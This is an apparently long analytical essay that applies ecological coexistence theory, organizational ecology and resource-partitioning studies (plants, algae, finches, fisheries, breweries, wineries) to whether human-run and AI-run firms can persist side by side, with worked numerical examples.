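An equalizing change might raise the human-run population's maximum growth rate by a fifth, while each competitor still reduces that growth by the same absolute amount. This divides both a₂₁ and a₂₂ by 1.2. The overlap stays at 0.66 and the limit at 1.51, but the fitness ratio falls to 1.38, and human-run organizations settle at about 16%. Chesson's ecological example is a predator that kills mainly the dominant species. The dominant species then needs more food to replace its losses, so its advantage shrinks and the weaker species may persist.

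The equalizing change works only because the overlap is already below 1. At full overlap, the lower and upper limits both equal 1, and no fitness ratio lies between them, so even two equally fit species can't coexist stably. According to Chesson, they can remain at many different mixtures, but neither tends to recover when it becomes rare. In a finite population, chance shifts the mixture until one species disappears. According to neutral theory, many real communities are like this, with new species and immigrants replacing the species that die out.

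If equality is not quite perfect, equalizing only delays exclusion. Suppose two populations with full overlap start at the same size, and the growth rate of one exceeds that of the other by a constant gap g per year. After t years, the leader is e^(gt) times as large as the other. The weaker population's share is down to 1% when the leader is 99 times as large, which takes ln(99)/g, or about 4.6/g years. With a gap of 0.5 a year, that is about 9 years. With a gap of 0.05, it is about 92 years. (Hardin's savings bank follows the same formula, with a gap of about 0.0001.)

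A delay of 92 years would matter a lot to the people running and working for those organizations. But the weaker side would lose ground throughout, and whatever kept the gap small would have to last all 92 years.

The gap in growth rates can stay constant even while conditions fluctuate. Barabás and colleagues show this with two species that compete for nest sites. Each species' growth rate is its birth rate multiplied by the fraction of sites that are empty, minus its death rate. If the birth rates are equal, the gap is the difference in death rates, however many sites are empty. A storm that destroys half the occupied nests makes room for both species but doesn't change the gap. So a disturbance can ease competition without slowing exclusion, contrary to what ecologists long believed.

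### Testing the theory with plants and microbes

The most direct test of stabilization would be to remove it from a real community. Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, came close to this with annual plants from serpentine soil, a thin, rocky soil where many species grow together. They sowed plots with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among ten species. In some plots, they let the plants grow without intervention and harvested their seeds. For the others, they measured survival and reproduction, then used a model to calculate how many seeds each species would have left if niche differences had given it no advantage when rare. They sowed the next year's plot with that mixture.

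Without niche differences, the species' predicted growth rates varied by several orders of magnitude, enough for rapid exclusion. After two generations, Shannon diversity was a third lower than in the plots where niche differences still operated. This index rises with both the number of species and how evenly the community is divided among them. In a separate experiment, Levine and HilleRisLambers changed how common each species was and found that its growth rate rose when it became rare.

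Two generations is probably too short to observe the whole process of exclusion, and the treatment relied on a model to work out what the plants would have done. The second experiment partly makes up for this because it looked directly for the advantage of rarity. UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity* quotes Levine as saying that ecologists had long assumed niches mattered but had never tested their importance in the field.

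Barabás and colleagues compile several other studies that estimated the overlap and the fitness ratio for pairs of species, and the results vary widely. Chu and Adler used maps of individual plants in five western North American grasslands, covering 13 to 40 years. The average fitness ratio was 1.5, the same as in the worked example, but the average overlap was only 0.29. At that overlap, the weaker species could persist at a fitness ratio of up to about 3.4, so these grasslands had far more stabilization than coexistence required.

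Narwani and colleagues found a much narrower margin among algae in laboratory cultures. All but one of the fitness ratios were below 1.3. However, the overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and the theory predicted coexistence for only about half the species. Two studies of Californian annual plants concluded that most pairs should not be able to coexist.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured competition. The Californian studies measured it at a single time and place, which misses any mechanism that depends on variation between years or locations. Chu and Adler's records included both kinds of variation. The same problem may affect many other experiments. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* covers experiments in fields, gardens and greenhouses and finds consistently fewer niche dimensions (independent ways in which competitors can differ) than species.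 It notes that models based on such data very rarely predict coexistence, even though many plant species live side by side in nature. In *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions*, researchers checked 1,012 combinations of three or more plant species and found too few coexisting ones to analyze properly.

These results suggest that a short study of competition between human-run and AI-run firms could underestimate their ability to coexist. A study of one product in one year might find that one kind excludes the other, even if variation between places or over time would let both persist. The plant studies don't show how large this error would be for firms.

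They also don't settle which of the two quantities matters more. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* reports invasion tests on pairs of yeast and bacterial strains, which measured how well the weaker strain grew when rare. Differences in fitness accounted for 48% of the variation in that growth, and niche overlap for less than 9%. *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes niche differences instead. In meadows on the Qinghai–Tibetan Plateau, the direction a slope faced affected niche differences but not fitness differences.

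However, Gong and colleagues didn't measure either quantity directly, which is impractical in a meadow with dozens of long-lived species. They inferred fitness differences from how unevenly the species shared the total plant mass. Unevenness is a doubtful measure of fitness differences because shares also depend on overlap. In the worked example, the stabilizing change raised the human-run share from zero to 9% without changing the fitness ratio. Market share would be a poor measure of competitive advantage for the same reason.

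### When the invasion test gives the wrong answer

Some populations need a minimum size to grow. Animals that hunt in groups or have trouble finding mates may decline once there are too few of them, even with plenty of food and no rivals. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Two such species both fail the invasion test because neither can increase from very low numbers, but they may still coexist if both start out numerous enough.

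Barabás and colleagues model two weakly competing species, each of which needs a density of at least 0.5 to grow and would reach 2 on its own. If both start well above the minimum, they coexist stably at a density of about 1.86 each. If either then falls too far, it dies out.

Human-run organizations may have such a threshold. A human-run accounting firm, for example, relies on schools that train accountants, and those schools need enough students to stay open. If so, human-run firms could persist even if they failed the invasion test, because they start out common. But a temporary collapse could become permanent, since a few surviving firms couldn't rebuild the profession even if conditions improved.

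A newcomer can also pass the test and still die out. In another model from Barabás and colleagues, the newcomer increases when rare and drives the established species towards extinction, but cannot persist without it, so both species die out.

With three or more competitors, indirect effects become important. Barabás and colleagues give an example in which three species coexist at densities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.28. Without the first, the other two cannot coexist. If the second then wins, the first cannot return, so the three fail the invasion test even though they can coexist. Species can also pass the test but fail to coexist. In a rock-paper-scissors community, each species can invade when another dominates, yet the swings in their densities may keep growing until some die out. A market with human-run firms, AI-run firms and a distinct population of hybrids could have similar complications,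 so grouping the hybrids with either of the others might change the prediction.

These examples depend on special features such as a minimum size or a third competitor. If two populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations above, passing both halves of the test guarantees that they coexist. Barabás and colleagues consider the test most useful when there are very few species or their interactions are simple. For larger communities, Song and colleagues suggest combining it with other mathematical checks on whether all the species persist.

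### Overlap and fitness change together

Chesson's theory is easiest to use if stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms can be changed independently, but in the worked example one change affected both. Raising a₂₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 weakened the human-run population, increasing the fitness ratio from 1.50 to 1.66. It also raised the overlap, which lowered the largest ratio that population could survive from 1.67 to 1.51.

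Song and colleagues argue that this is the normal case. They use a model in which food varies along a scale, like seeds from small to large, and is most plentiful in the middle. Each species has a preferred point on the scale and eats less of the food further away. Suppose two species both prefer the middle, and one shifts its preference by one standard deviation of its diet. By their formulas, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.78, so the species that moved can tolerate a fitness ratio of up to 1.28.

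But it has also moved to where there is less food. If the food supply is half as widely spread as each species' diet, the fitness ratio rises to 1.49 and the species that moved dies out. If the supply is twice as widely spread as the diet, the ratio is only 1.11 and both survive. A human-run firm that leaves the mass market for a specialty would face a similar trade-off, with fewer AI-run rivals but also fewer customers. Its survival would depend on how widely demand is spread.

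The connection also implies that species can coexist stably only once they differ substantially. *A niche for neutrality*, by Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, described niches as stabilizing mechanisms and neutrality as equal fitness. Barabás and colleagues cite it for the opposite claim, that very similar species can coexist stably because they have nearly equal fitness and therefore need hardly any stabilization. But Song and colleagues show that when two identical species begin to differ slightly, the fitness ratio usually changes in proportion to the difference, while the overlap falls only in proportion to its square. If a difference of 0.1 moves the fitness ratio to 1.1, for instance, the overlap might fall by only 0.01. Stable coexistence would then require a fitness ratio below about 1.01. Similarly, a human-run firm that offers almost the same product as its AI-run rival, with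 a slight personal touch, may put itself at a disadvantage by being different without reducing competition much.

According to Song and colleagues, Chesson holds that overlap and the fitness ratio can vary independently under the right constraints. In the food model, for example, changing a species' death rate or the total supply of food changes the fitness ratio but not the overlap, as did the equalizing change in the worked example. Song and colleagues accept that such cases exist but find that they require very specific conditions, especially when the aim is to change overlap without changing fitness.

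Barabás and colleagues conclude that stabilization and competitive advantage are summary statistics, comparable to a country's GDP and its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Their argument concerns a version of the theory that covers any number of species and defines stabilization as the average of the species' scaled growth rates when rare. Two species with scaled rates of 10 and 10 have the same average as two with 21 and −1, but only the first pair can coexist. The averages add no information to the separate growth rates.

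The two-competitor condition is mathematically correct despite this criticism, because it only restates the two halves of the invasion test. But it would be a mistake to label a policy or technology "stabilizing" or "equalizing" in advance and assume that it leaves the other quantity unchanged. For example, a subsidy intended to be equalizing also increases the overlap if human-run firms spend it on competing for the AI-run firms' customers. The forecaster then has to estimate all four coefficients again.

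## Treating organizations as competing populations

The conditions for coexistence apply to firms only if firms behave like populations, with growth rates that depend on how many competitors they have. In 1977, the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that they do, in a paper that launched the field of organizational ecology. Most of their colleagues thought organizations were shaped by adaptation, with managers watching for threats and opportunities and changing the organization to meet them. Hannan and Freeman accepted that managers do this, but doubted that it was the main reason organizations vary so much. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *The population ecology of organizations*, they treated organizations as largely inert. If individual organizations seldom change, the mix changes mainly because some kinds fail more often and founders start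 more of others.

### Forms, foundings and failures

In organizational ecology, the counterpart of a species is an organizational form, a blueprint for turning inputs into products or services. Researchers can recognize a form by its official structure, by who actually does the work, or by what people inside and outside the organization consider the proper way to run it. A population is all the organizations of one form in a given market or region. Foundings count as births and failures as deaths.

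Human-run and AI-run organizations could qualify as two forms, because they differ in who has authority over the main decisions. But Hannan and Freeman also wanted the members of a population to be vulnerable to the same changes, and human-run restaurants and human-run hedge funds are mostly vulnerable to different ones. The analogy therefore works best for one market at a time.

Geroski (2000), in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, explains that organizational ecologists define a population by the resources it uses and how it uses them. On that basis, he thought Amazon and Walmart probably belonged to different populations, though both were retailers. By the same reasoning, a heavily automated human-run insurer may be closer to an AI-run insurer than to a small human-run brokerage. The two insurers' niches could overlap a great deal even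 though humans run one and AI runs the other.

Hannan and Freeman used the Lotka–Volterra equations, as Gause had. In a market with H human-run firms and A AI-run firms, the growth rate per member of the human-run population is

g − bH − cA

where g is the growth rate in an empty market, b is how much each additional human-run firm lowers it, and c is how much each additional AI-run firm lowers it. The competition coefficient is c/b. A researcher who has counted both kinds of firm over many years, or in many towns, can estimate b and c by finding the values that best fit the recorded growth rates.

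Suppose the fitted annual growth rates are 0.10 − 0.0005H − 0.0003A for human-run firms and 0.30 − 0.001A − 0.0005H for AI-run firms, where H and A are the numbers of each. Alone, the human-run population would settle at 200 firms and the AI-run one at 300. The competition coefficients are 0.6 and 0.5, so the niche overlap is √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. Both populations persist, with about 29 human-run firms and 286 AI-run ones. But if the true coefficient on A in the human-run equation is 0.0004 instead of 0.0003, a small human-run population facing 300 AI-run firms would shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 1%, and would die out. Telling these cases apart would require very precise estimates.

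Geroski complains that organizational ecologists rely too much on single-population models, partly because multi-population models are difficult to apply to data. Single-population studies typically find that foundings become more frequent as a new population grows, then less frequent as it fills its niche. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987) applied this kind of analysis to American labor unions, using records from 1836 to 1985.

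The usual explanation for the rise and fall combines two effects. At first, each new organization makes its form more familiar to customers, suppliers and regulators, which makes the next one easier to start. Organizational ecologists call this legitimation. Later, crowding becomes the stronger effect. Geroski notes other possible explanations, such as that the number of firms may simply follow the size of the market.

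Because of legitimation, AI-run firms could need a minimum population to survive, as some animal species do. The first few might fail because banks won't lend to them, even if the hundredth would do well. But Geroski suspects that commercial organizations earn acceptance mainly through what they sell. If he is right, an AI-run firm that offers ordinary bookkeeping may need little legitimation.

### Translating the terms

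The first section introduced most of the ecological vocabulary. The table adds where each term fits organizations loosely.

| Term in ecology | Counterpart among organizations | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate per member | Foundings minus closures, plus or minus conversions, divided by the number of organizations of that form | A form can also spread when one organization gets bigger |
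| Limiting factor | Customers' spending, skilled workers, investment, computing power | Firms can enlarge some of these themselves, for example by advertising |
| Carrying capacity | The number of firms that can break even | It changes with prices and fixed costs |
| Niche overlap | How far the two forms depend on the same customers and inputs | Firms choose their overlap and can change it |
| Rarity | One form holds a tiny part of a market that the other fills | A single firm can be rare by count and dominant by sales |

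Differences in size are the biggest difficulty in treating organizations as populations. Adult mice are all roughly the same size, but one AI-run retailer could have more sales than 400 human-run shops. Counting firms would then make the AI-run form look rare even if it dominated the market, so sales or productive capacity is often a better measure of a population. The form's success would also depend on the luck of a single firm, whereas the invasion test assumes enough newcomers for luck to average out.

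Counts can also mislead in the other direction. According to Geroski, most markets go through at least one shakeout, in which many producers disappear, often while total sales are still growing. The number of human-run firms could fall steeply in such a shakeout even if human-run firms lost no sales to AI-run firms.

Geroski derives a market's carrying capacity from firms' sales and costs. If all firms are alike, their combined profit is θS − Nf, where S is total sales, θ is the margin (the share of each sale left after variable costs), N is the number of firms and f is each firm's fixed cost. The carrying capacity is the number of firms at which profit reaches zero, N = θS/f. With sales of $50 million, a margin of 20% and fixed costs of $500,000 per firm, the market supports 20 firms. If AI halves fixed costs, it supports 40. If a price war also halves the margin, the number returns to 20.

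### The lowest break-even price

Tilman's R* rule has a close counterpart in markets. The derivation that follows uses Geroski's point that a firm must at least break even to survive, but it is an inference, because he doesn't compare this condition with R*.

Assume that every firm sells the same product and that each type of firm has a cost per unit that doesn't depend on how much it produces. This cost covers wages, computing and the return the owners require, so it is also the type's break-even price, P*. Let the type's output grow at the rate s(p − P*), where p is the market price and s measures how quickly output responds to profit. The type expands when the price is above P* and shrinks when it is below. The market price falls as total output rises.

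For example, suppose human-run firms can prepare a tax return for $60 and AI-run firms for $40, and customers buy 1,000 − 10p returns a week at a price of p dollars. Human-run firms alone would sell 400 returns at $60. An AI-run firm that enters at this price makes $20 on each return, so it expands and others follow. Once AI-run firms sell 100 returns and human-run firms still sell 400, the price is $50. Human-run firms lose $10 on each return and start to shrink, while AI-run firms keep growing until they sell 600 returns at $40. A human-run firm that tried to come back would lose $20 on each return.

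The type of organization with the lowest break-even price excludes the rest. Price corresponds to the resource in Tilman's model, because each population grows until it has driven the price down to the lowest level at which it can maintain itself. As with R*, how fast a population grows doesn't affect which one wins. Human-run firms could respond to profit ten times as fast as AI-run firms and would still disappear if their break-even price were higher.

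The larger the cost gap, the faster this happens. If both types respond equally fast, their growth rates differ by s times the gap in break-even prices, whatever the market price is. If s is 0.01 per dollar per year, a $20 gap makes the growth rates differ by 0.2 per year. If the two types start with equal output, the human-run share then falls to 1% in about 23 years. With a $1 gap, it would take about 460 years.

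The rule fails if either of its main assumptions is false. If customers see the two products as different, the products no longer share a single price. If AI-run firms bid up the price of computing power as they expand, their break-even price rises and may reach that of the human-run firms before the AI-run firms have taken the whole market.

### The limits of exclusion in industries

Geroski considers competitive exclusion implausible in its most extreme form, but he thinks economists can learn from it. In the standard economic account, profits attract new firms that make exactly the same product, and prices fall. Geroski expects entrants to make a different product if they can, unless they are much more efficient. Competition then divides the market into segments, and prices need not fall as far. A weaker population can protect itself in the same way, by specializing in resources that the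 stronger one doesn't use intensively.

There is a limit to how finely firms can divide a market. Geroski uses the concept of a strategic market, which is the smallest range of products and territory that a firm must serve to remain viable. Where economies of scale are large and customers all want much the same thing, strategic markets are broad, and a firm that serves only a small group is vulnerable to bigger producers with lower costs. Where tastes vary and scale matters little, small firms can survive on a few customers. (The next section looks at how large generalists and small specialists divide a market.)

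Geroski's break-even formula suggests that being small may not protect human-run firms for long. Suppose a specialist law practice has fixed costs of $150,000 a year, mostly its partners' pay, and a margin of 30%. It needs sales of $500,000 to break even. An AI-run practice with the same margin and fixed costs of $15,000 needs only $50,000. It could enter specialties too small for any human-run practice, as well as those that human-run practices already serve. The human-run practice would then need another advantage to keep its clients, such as their preference for dealing with a person.

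### What firms can do that organisms cannot

Firms can copy their competitors. A human-run firm can adopt an AI-run firm's software or pricing methods while its managers keep authority over the main decisions. This narrows the cost gap, so the fitness ratio moves towards 1. It may also make the two firms' products more alike, which increases their niche overlap.

Organizations can also merge. Geroski points out that birds never combine into a bigger and better bird, even within a species. Companies often combine, sometimes in waves, because each fears that a competitor will buy it first. If an AI-run firm buys a human-run one and takes over its decisions, the human-run population loses a member, even if that member was thriving.

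In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a competing population with no members has no effect. But managers plan ahead, so they react to competitors that haven't arrived yet. Geroski gives the example of a monopolist facing firms that would enter the market if it charged more than its average cost. The monopolist will probably keep its price at average cost, even though nobody else is selling. Similarly, the prospect of AI-run firms entering a market might limit the prices human-run firms can charge before any AI-run firm has opened.

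Finally, firms can create demand. By investing in advertising, distribution or a better product, they can turn a small market into a mass market. Geroski also suggests that a large firm's general-purpose product may stimulate demand for customized versions, which smaller firms can supply. In that case, growth in one population raises the other's carrying capacity, and the competition coefficient could be negative.

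### Conversion without failure

The most serious difference is that a firm can change type. Such conversions could eliminate a population on their own, but as the first section noted, a count of bankruptcies does not include them. Suppose every human-run firm in a market is profitable, none closes and nobody starts a new one, but each year 5% of the remaining human-run firms hand their main decisions to AI systems. About half of the original firms would still be human-run after 14 years, and about a tenth after 45.

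Conversion also makes the competition coefficients harder to interpret. If owners convert because they see AI-run neighbours doing well, each additional AI-run firm lowers the growth rate of the human-run population even if it takes no customers. A researcher who fitted the equation above would find a positive value of c and might mistake imitation for competition. (The economic model by Imas, Koh and Legg, which a later section describes, also treats displacement within firms separately from displacement between them.)

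Conversion and exclusion will often have the same causes. An owner whose customers pay extra for human judgment would lose those customers by converting, so a secure niche discourages both. But some owners have other reasons to convert. For example, the founder of a profitable company may retire without a successor and leave an AI system in charge.

Hannan and Freeman knew about this problem. They had earlier proposed defining fitness as the probability that a form would persist in a given environment, which covered both failures and changes of form. In the 1977 paper they called this premature and chose to start with situations where inertia was strong enough to make a change of form unlikely.

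### How far inertia answers the problem

Hannan and Freeman gave several reasons to expect strong inertia in organizations. A company has already paid for equipment and trained specialists that it cannot easily use for something else. Its leaders know only part of what happens inside it. Any reorganization takes resources from someone, who resists at once, while the benefits come later and are spread across the whole organization. An organization's history also rules out some options. For instance, few research universities would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching.

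Success can add to inertia. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) describe how organizations become reliable and accountable by writing down their goals and standardizing their routines. Reproducing the same structure every day also makes it hard to change. Under the theory, attempts to change an organization's core features should increase its risk of failure. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derive the theorem that selection raises the median level of inertia in a closed population over time.

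If established firms are this rigid, most of the shift towards AI would come from new AI-run firms, and the ecological equations would describe it fairly well. But inertia would also make human-run firms slower to convert, and perhaps slower to cut costs or find new customers, so it wouldn't help them survive.

Geroski finds it unreasonable to assume that organizations do not change. Economists usually assume that firms adapt fairly easily at some cost, and he suggests that both assumptions may be wrong. High barriers to entry, for example, keep out new competitors and weaken the pressure on established firms to adapt, so neither entry nor adaptation happens. When the barriers fall, both may happen together.

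Inertia may also be a weak obstacle to this change. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies hand over authority so gradually that no single step looks like a reorganization. Hannan and Freeman's obstacles would probably slow an open vote to put an AI system in charge much more than they would slow this gradual handover.

### Fishing groups in Cook Inlet

Few studies have applied Chesson's theory to competing groups of people. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* (Loring, 2016) applies it to the salmon fisheries of Upper Cook Inlet in Alaska, where groups compete for salmon swimming upriver. One commercial fleet uses drifting nets, and another, the set-netters, uses nets at fixed sites. Sport anglers also take salmon, as do Alaskans who fish for food with dip nets. In 2013 the commercial catch was about 4 million fish, and the sport and dip-net fisheries on the Kenai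 River each took between 400,000 and 500,000.

Loring justifies the analogy partly on the grounds that fishers don't easily change how they fish. Many are strongly attached to their way of fishing, and commercial permits tie set-netters to particular equipment and places. Switching to another commercial fishery would be very expensive, since a drift permit and equipment cost over $200,000.

For decades, the groups coexisted. They fished in different places, and managers closed the commercial fishery on Fridays so that more salmon would reach the anglers at the weekend. The dip-net catch rose from about 100,000 fish in 1996 to more than 500,000 in 2012, without any obvious effect on the other groups. This might show that their niches were different enough. But Loring also considers that sockeye salmon, the main commercial species, may have been so plentiful that the groups hardly limited one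 another.

The decline of king salmon, another species, gave some evidence on this. In 2012 managers closed the set-net and sport fisheries to protect it. Set-netters on the east side of the inlet got one day of fishing before their closure, and their catch for the year was 82% below average. It stayed below average in 2013 and 2014. Anglers lost two weeks but had above-average catches in both 2012 and 2013, partly because they could fish for other species, while set-netters depended almost entirely on sockeye, with pink salmon every other year. Loring concludes that coexistence had not been stable and that the abundance of fish had supported it.

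Sport-fishing advocates then sought a law to eliminate set-netting, although anglers had caught more king salmon than the east-side set-netters in most years since 1996. Competing organizations, unlike competing species, can try to outlaw each other.

Loring uses Chesson's terms loosely. He classifies resilience, the ability to recover from a setback, as an equalizing mechanism, whereas in Chesson's theory recovery from low numbers indicates stable coexistence. He also doesn't estimate niche overlap or the fitness ratio, so the study can't show how close the set-netters were to exclusion. It does give a reason to doubt that peaceful coexistence during a boom will last. While demand for accounting is growing quickly, human-run and AI-run accounting firms might both expand, even if one would exclude the other once the market stopped growing.

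Loring also considers people who move from one group to another. He argues that such movement doesn't show that a group is failing to persist. What matters is whether people choose to move or circumstances force them to. Applied to conversion, this distinction would separate an owner who prefers to let an AI system run the firm from one who has no other way to stay in business, although the human-run population shrinks by one in both cases.

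### When people can switch freely

Switching was expensive in Cook Inlet, but *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who can change how they use AI whenever they see someone else doing better. Some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work. The model covers individuals, not firms, but their choice resembles the one between a human-run and an AI-run organization.

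Each person in the model has a level of skill. In every generation, people try to learn from the most skilled person available. The typical learner falls short of that person by an amount called the learning error, but results vary, and in a large population a few learners surpass the person they learned from. AI reduces both the error and the spread of results, and substitute use reduces them more. People also compare themselves with someone chosen at random, and are more likely to copy that person's use of AI the further ahead that person is.

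The table shows what this does in one generation of 1,000 people. Complement use reduces the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitute use reduces each by 50%. These reductions come from one of the paper's comparisons, but the starting values of 5 and 1 are made up for illustration. The last two columns give expected skill relative to the best person of the previous generation.

| Use of AI | Learning error | Spread | Average learner | Best of 1,000 |
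| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 1.00 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4.0 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.50 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute users do best on average, so people copy substitute use. But the next generation learns from the best person in the group, and that person is better in a group of complement users. In the paper's simulations of separate populations, substitute use gave higher median skill at first, but complement use overtook it after 18 generations.

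When everyone can learn from everyone, complement users lose this benefit, because substitute users learn from the same outstanding people. Zhong and colleagues find that both kinds of AI user then displace non-users. But substitute users can also invade a population of complement users, and substitute use is the only strategy that survives.

Dividing the population into groups can reverse the result. Zhong and colleagues split 1,000 people into three groups: one without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users at the start. When 85% of encounters were reserved for people's own group, complement use gradually spread to all three groups and became dominant. The boundaries slowed the spread of substitute use long enough for the complement group to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied it. In a broader set of simulations with different parameters, complement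 use spread only when more than 90% of encounters were reserved this way. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes became more common by chance, but substitute users later invaded.

Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving the boundaries between organizations. But firms seem unlikely to maintain boundaries this strong, since employees change jobs and consultants sell the same methods to competitors. The model also gives little reason to expect coexistence, because although groups change which strategy becomes dominant, one does so with or without them.

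The paper acknowledges that its model of cultural learning has little direct empirical support. The model also treats the effects of AI as fixed. If developers made systems whose output varied more, people who use AI as a substitute would lose less variation, and the boundaries of groups that use it as a complement would protect a smaller advantage.

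## Dividing the customers

Human-run firms that cannot match the break-even price of AI-run firms might still survive by selling to different customers. Since the 1950s, ecologists have studied how animals divide their food, and sociologists later developed a similar theory for firms and tested it on brewers and wineries. In both cases, the weaker side is safe only while something keeps the stronger side out of the weaker side's part of the niche.

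### How different competitors must be

Five species of warbler, all insect-eaters of similar size, breed in the same spruce forests of the north-eastern United States. In the 1950s Robert MacArthur divided the trees into zones, by height and by distance from the trunk, and timed how long each species fed in each zone. Cape May warblers fed mainly on the outer branches near the top, bay-breasted warblers in the shaded interior about halfway up, and myrtle warblers lower down and over a wider range. A species that became numerous would use up the insects in its own zones first, so it would limit its own growth more than its rivals'.

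In 1967 MacArthur and Levins asked how similar species could be and still coexist, a limit that ecologists call limiting similarity. In the food-scale model described earlier, let each species' diet form a bell curve with standard deviation w. If the centres of two diets are a distance d apart, the competition coefficient is

α = e^(−d²/4w²)

Suppose two species live 2d apart on this scale and a third tries to enter midway between them. All three have the same carrying capacity, K. The coefficient between the two outer species is α⁴, because they are twice as far from each other as from the newcomer, and each outer population settles at K/(1 + α⁴). The newcomer can grow if K is larger than 2αK/(1 + α⁴). This requires α to be below about 0.54, so d must be at least about 1.56w.

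Ecologists hoped to find a constant of this kind in nature. In 1959 Hutchinson pointed out that the beaks or jaws of coexisting species often differed in length by a factor of about 1.3. But in 1977 Henry Horn and Robert May found about the same ratio in sets of recorders, frying pans and children's bicycles, so the ratio was poor evidence of competition.

The theoretical minimum didn't hold up either, because it depends on the shape of the diets and on the carrying capacities. With suitable capacities, arbitrarily similar species can coexist, though the more similar they are, the more exactly the capacities have to match. Chesson's condition leads to the same conclusion for two competitors. In this model their niche overlap equals α, so a competitor with a disadvantage of 1.1 needs a distance of at least 0.62w, and one with a disadvantage of 1.5 needs at least 1.27w. By analogy, the amount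 by which a human-run firm must differ from its AI-run rivals grows with its disadvantage.

### Growing apart

Competition can also make competitors more different. In character displacement, two species evolve greater differences where they live together. Peter and Rosemary Grant observed this on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. During a drought in 1977, medium ground finches with big beaks survived best because they could crack the large seeds that remained, and average beak size increased. In 1982, the large ground finch, which eats those seeds more efficiently, began to breed on the island. During another severe drought in 2003 and 2004, the two species used up most of the large seeds. This time, the medium ground finches with big beaks died in the greatest numbers, and the species' average beak size decreased.

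The finches changed through deaths, which was possible only because their beaks already varied. Firms can move away from a competitor on purpose and without waiting a generation, but large firms often move towards one another.

### Why concentration can make room for small firms

The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed the resource-partitioning model in 1985 to explain why small firms often multiply in industries that a few big companies dominate. *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations* (Swaminathan, 2001) restates the argument. At first, many generalists (firms that sell to a wide range of customers) each offer something slightly different. Economies of scale favour large firms, so the generalists compete for the centre of the market, where most customers are, and the smaller ones fail. The survivors are larger but offer much the same thing, and together they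 cover a narrower range of tastes than the original firms did. Specialists can then serve the customers at the edges without competing directly with the generalists.

Suppose, for example, that customers' tastes run from 0 to 100, with the most customers at 50 and steadily fewer towards either end. Three generalists, centred at 35, 50 and 65, each serve everyone within 20 points. Together they cover tastes from 15 to 85 and leave out 9% of customers. Then the outer two fail, and the survivor expands to serve everyone within 25 points. It now has 75% of the market, and no firm suits the other 25%. If there are 10,000 customers and a specialist needs 200 of them, the customers left out can now support 12 specialists, up from 4.

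George (2002), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains why the survivor stops there: it may find it too expensive to spread its efforts over the segments that its rivals left. The model therefore needs three things:

- Customers' tastes must vary enough for the edges to support a firm.
- Economies of scale must be strong enough to concentrate the centre.
- Generalists must be unable to serve the edges cheaply, or unable to do so credibly.

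*Resource distributions and market partitioning* (Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn, 2002) applies the argument about tastes to Dutch daily newspapers between 1968 and 1994. The more alike readers are, the more the market should concentrate in a few large papers. In the computer simulations in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition* (Carroll and Kovács, 2010), large organizations dominated when only scale mattered. The market divided between large and small firms when firms with narrow niches also had an advantage.

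### Beer drinkers who cared about the brewer

Around 1980, American brewing was concentrated and seemed likely to stay that way. George counts 43 brewing firms in 1983 and more than 1,400 by the middle of 2000, almost all the new ones small. Carroll and Swaminathan studied the change in a 2000 paper. According to AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?*, they used records of when breweries of each type opened and closed to test whether rising concentration led more specialists to open and fewer to close. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported the model.

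They also found that flavour couldn't explain the result. The big brewers had responded to the growth in specialty beer by making their own. George reports that some of these beers were as good as the small brewers' and sometimes more consistent, but they did not stop the small firms. Many customers wanted beer from a small, independent brewer and turned against a beer once they knew a mass producer had made it. Some big brewers hid their connection to their specialty labels, and small brewers tried to expose it. Carroll and Swaminathan describe contented drinkers who looked "crestfallen" on learning that a big company had made their favourite specialty beer.

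However, Swaminathan warned in UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* that expansion is self-defeating for a brewery that owes its success to being small. He and Carroll saw industries dividing into large generalists, small specialists and a vulnerable group in between.

The preference isn't universal either. George notes that people in Hong Kong remembered home brewing for its uneven quality and doubtful hygiene. Small American airlines advertised their links with large ones. A human-run clinic might likewise lose patients who associate people with mistakes.

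### Wineries and their large neighbours

The wine study gives more precise estimates. The United States had 989 wineries in 1940, 330 in 1967 and 1,327 in 1990. Of those open in 1990, 1,140 were farm wineries, which are small producers of better wine. Over the same fifty years, the four largest firms' share of the industry's capacity rose from 23% to 52%. Swaminathan followed 1,711 farm wineries that opened between 1941 and 1990, and analyzed deaths among the 1,389 whose records were complete enough. Of these, 416 died.

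The table gives the direction of his main estimates, each with the other factors held constant.

| Change | Foundings of farm wineries | Death rate of farm wineries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher concentration in the industry | More | Lower |
| Larger mass producers | More | Higher |
| More brands per mass producer | Fewer | Lower |
| More advertising by mass producers | Fewer | Higher |
| More imported wine | Fewer | Lower |
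| State law favouring farm wineries | More | Higher |

Carroll's model predicts the result in the first row. Each extra percentage point of concentration, beyond what the mass producers' size, brands and advertising accounted for, was associated with a death rate about 4% lower.

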